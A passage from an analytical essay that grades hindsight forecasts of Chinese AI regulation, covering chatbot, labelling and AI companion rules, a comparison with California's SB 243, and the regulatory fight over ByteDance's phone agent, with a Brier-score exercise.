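| Chatbot rules | The usual banned content, filing and a security assessment | All three, plus duties on training data | Hit: most duties came from existing rules |
| Content labels | More detailed labels on AI-made media | Visible and hidden labels since September 2025 | Hit: the CAC had already signed a rule requiring labels |
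| AI companion measures | Identity checks, spending limits and fixed hours for minors | Minor mode and a ban on virtual partners for minors; reminders for all users; no fixed hours | Partial: right about protecting minors, wrong about fixed hours, nothing on adults |
| Agent policy | User consent and filing | Both, plus tiers of decision authority, identity codes and consent from app developers | Partial: older rules covered data, but not software that acts for its user |
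| General AI law | None by the end of 2026 | None passed | Hit: but only by predicting no change |
| Catastrophic-risk policy | None | Non-binding frameworks covering weapons and loss of control | Miss: internet law had no counterpart |

Counting a partial as half, the procedure scores four out of six, or 67 per cent.

The chatbot result is less impressive than it looks. On The China Project podcast in April 2023, Schaefer said the deep synthesis provisions clearly covered ChatGPT, although regulators had not been thinking of generative AI when they wrote them. Daum was surprised that an update came so soon. A careful forecaster in December 2022 might therefore have correctly described most of what a chatbot rule would contain, but wrongly predicted that no new rule would be issued.

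The training data requirements were not a complete surprise either. As Abiri and Huang (2023) point out in *A Red Flag?*, Article 14 of the deep synthesis provisions already required companies to keep their training data secure. But it did not require the data to be true, accurate or diverse.

### How hindsight and broad categories inflate the score

Two of the three hits were easy, because labels were already in a signed rule and "no general law" would have been right in almost any year. Without those two subjects, the score falls to two out of four. If the chatbot forecast also counts as partial, because the need for a new rule was unclear, the score is 1.5 out of four, or about 38 per cent. The score therefore depends on how the same facts are graded.

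Broad categories have a similar effect. The forecast "China will act against addiction to AI companions" would count as fully correct. A more specific forecast, based on the gaming rules, was that minors would be limited to a fixed number of hours, but the companion measures contain no such limit. Some apps adopted daily limits anyway, so a generous grader could count even that forecast as a success.

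The subjects were also chosen with hindsight. All six had attracted official attention by 2026, so the table leaves out any product for which the procedure would have predicted a rule that never came. Hindsight also makes the first step, naming the product, too easy. Few people in 2022 would have named a phone agent or a chatbot's emotional pull as the next problem, and without a named product a forecaster has nothing to match.

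A fairer test would start now. The forecaster would list products and harms, fix the date and wording of each prediction, and let someone else grade the results. The list should include subjects on which the forecaster expects nothing to happen.

### California's companion law

California has no record of internet control like China's, but it adopted similar rules on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, six months before the CAC issued its final measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, calls the Chinese rules the world's first such framework, which is true only if California's law doesn't count as one.

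Singer and Sheehan describe both sets of rules as requiring companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, remind them to take breaks, and refer people at risk of self-harm to help. New York has also passed a law on AI companions. China's twenty years of gaming limits are therefore not needed to explain these safeguards. A forecaster who knew only about the Character.AI lawsuit and what the products did could have guessed most of them.

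The two cases are not fully independent. Singer and Sheehan say the similarities might not be a coincidence, since Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and adapt what they find useful. The American lawsuit also influenced the debate in both countries. However, TC260 had listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, before Newsom signed the law, so the Chinese concern did not begin with the finished statute.

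China's past rules explain more about how the new ones work. In California, users can sue a company for damages, and companies have more freedom to choose how they reduce the risk of self-harm. China relies on the CAC, prescribed interventions and technical standards. The December 2025 draft required a security assessment once a service had more than one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. That requirement is clearly based on the 2018 assessments. Minor mode and the collection of guardians' contact details also have Chinese precedents.

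The same comparison can improve other forecasts. Before crediting the Chinese record with a correct prediction, a forecaster should ask what someone who knew only the technology and the foreign news would have predicted. For AI companions, the record helps predict which agency would regulate them and what procedures it would use, but it adds little about the basic safeguards. The record provides almost all the basis for predicting rules on political content, since California has nothing like the CAC's list of banned subjects.

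### Published forecasts and how they fared

Forecasts published at the time avoid part of the hindsight problem because they were made before the outcome was known. Several writers in 2023 expected strict rules to hold back Chinese chatbots. In April, Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, wrote for ChinaTalk that the party's priorities "may dramatically hinder" Chinese language models and leave the country a pace behind the West. That autumn, Abiri and Huang went further, arguing that the generative AI measures would slow development, that regulators may well have wanted this, and that China's caution could ease an international race to the bottom.

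The predicted slowdown is hard to find. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A year later, Singer and Sheehan wrote that Chinese companies had caught up quickly while carrying perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, and that officials had spent three years streamlining the process. Chinese AI might have advanced even faster without the rules, but nobody can observe that. Irene Zhang also worded her prediction cautiously enough that a small remaining gap, whatever its cause, would be consistent with it. Abiri and Huang's claim about motive has held up less well. By the time they published, the CAC had already softened its draft and promised support for computing power, and the later "AI+" plan called for much faster adoption.

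Irene Zhang did better on the details of the draft. She noted that existing models could not fully comply with its requirement for factual accuracy, and she called checking all the training data a herculean task. Three months later, the CAC weakened both requirements.

In spring 2023, The Diplomat doubted how much longer Chinese AI would thrive and warned that the party's obsession with information control could bring tighter rules. The doubt looks wrong so far. The warning was partly right. The July text was looser, but later rules added duties on labels and companions. The Diplomat also suggested that Beijing might have to tolerate some politically sensitive answers. The chatbot tests do allow a share of bad answers, though officials seem to accept far fewer on the most sensitive subjects.

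Predictions of a general AI law have been unreliable. The State Council missed its own timetable for a draft in both 2023 and 2024, so even a government's plans can be a poor forecast. Sheehan's expectation of a law "in the years ahead" has not been proved wrong, but it hardly could be, because it sets no deadline.

The best published forecast came slightly later, in February 2026, when Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften the companion draft's consent rule and thought it unlikely to impose such strict requirements on every chatbot. The final measures matched both predictions. Singer and Sheehan had a draft to work from and were looking only two months ahead, which is much easier than predicting an industry's future. Across these examples, people were better at spotting clauses that would not survive than at predicting how the rules would affect Chinese AI.

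### ByteDance's phone agent

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance announced an AI assistant built into the nubia M153, a phone made with the manufacturer ZTE. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $500) and sold out immediately, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) explains that the assistant used a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS. This let it read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps without their cooperation, and banks could not tell its taps from their customers'.

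Within days, users who ran WeChat through the assistant saw a warning about an abnormal login environment, and the app logged them out. Two large banks' apps also reportedly blocked the assistant (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*). The restrictions spread to the shopping site Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings. Tencent said it had taken no specific action and that WeChat's existing security controls may have reacted to the phone. The restrictions are well documented, but it is less certain that every company aimed them at ByteDance. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and then limited its use in financial and gaming apps.

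The procedure would have identified three harms at the end of that month:

- **Privacy:** A viral video showed a user's bank balance appearing on other devices logged in to Doubao. The privacy law already required consent.
- **Fraud:** A criminal who took over the assistant could move money. The 2022 fraud statute already applied.
- **Competition:** The assistant could take traffic from other companies' apps, or those companies could shut out a rival. Competition law covered both possibilities, though not clearly.

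The signs that regulators were drafting a rule were mixed. Media reported that they had summoned ByteDance's executives, but TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) quoted a source who denied it. A guideline issued that December was better evidence. According to Yang's *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (2026), it called for "dual authorisation", meaning that an agent needs permission from both the user and the app. Sacks's industry contacts in Beijing told her that regulators wanted to watch the phone in use before deciding what to do, but she did not publish this until March.

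China's goals for economic growth suggested that the rules would be lenient. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 aimed for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar products by 2027, a target the Cyberspace Administration of China later cited when explaining its agent policy. A ban would have worked against that target, and an assistant that orders coffee poses little threat to the party's control of public debate.

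The table gives probabilities that a forecaster could have defended at the time.

| Forecast for 2026 | Probability | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Text: an official document limits what agents may do for users | 85% | Yes, the May opinions |
| Text: the CAC issues a final binding rule written mainly for agents | 20% | No |
| Text: the industry ministry adds agent checks to its phone licensing | 30% | Yes, the November notice |
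| Text: an official document requires consent from app developers as well as users | 50% | Yes, the November notice |
| Enforcement: the authorities ban the phone or its assistant | 5% | No; the ministry licensed a second model |
| Enforcement: a court or regulator publicly restrains an agent from operating other companies' apps | 25% | Yes, a court injunction in April |

The 20 per cent figure is based on the CAC's first three AI rules, which covered algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Only the generative AI rule went from first warning to final text within a year. These three cases leave out concerns that never became rules, so the rate for a new concern should be lower than one in three.

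The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average of the squared gaps between each probability and its result (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. These six forecasts score about 0.23, barely better than guessing. Even that score deserves little trust, because anyone choosing the probabilities in December 2026 already knows the results.

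The procedure identified the harms correctly. According to National Business Daily, the November notice requires phone makers to assess fraud risks and test anti-fraud protections before a phone goes on the network, and to report major changes. The procedure's main error was about which institutions would act. The CAC has led most of China's AI rulemaking, but the industry ministry already licensed phones and could add conditions without a new regulation. A forecaster should therefore check who already controls whether a product can reach the market.

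The courts also moved faster than one would expect from the history of AI rules. On 30 April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard what Yang calls the first unfair-competition case over an AI agent and issued an injunction at the hearing. Yang says the court recognised dual authorisation. In August a payments industry association introduced a voluntary "know your agent" pact, and work began on a compulsory national standard.

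Dual authorisation was an open question. Ning (2026) reports in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* that legal scholars at a Fudan University seminar argued that an agent is the user's tool, so an app should not demand a second permission for everyday tasks. Most accepted an extra check for payments. Two lawyers there thought that companies blocked agents mainly to protect their business, while publicly citing security. An American appeals court had recently lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was visiting Amazon's site.

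ByteDance launched a consumer version of its assistant in September 2026, with a protocol that lets developers refuse access to their apps. By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, including 65 connected to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). If a developer did not reply within 30 days, the assistant gained access to the app by default. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yang that small developers might never see the announcement.

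Three weeks later the ministry's notice made the developer's agreement a condition of access. Xinhua described the clause more mildly, as pushing developers to say whether they consent. If the ministry enforces the stricter reading, ByteDance will have to drop its default and persuade developers one by one. The next question to forecast is whether, by the end of 2027, a phone agent may still operate an app whose developer has neither agreed nor refused.
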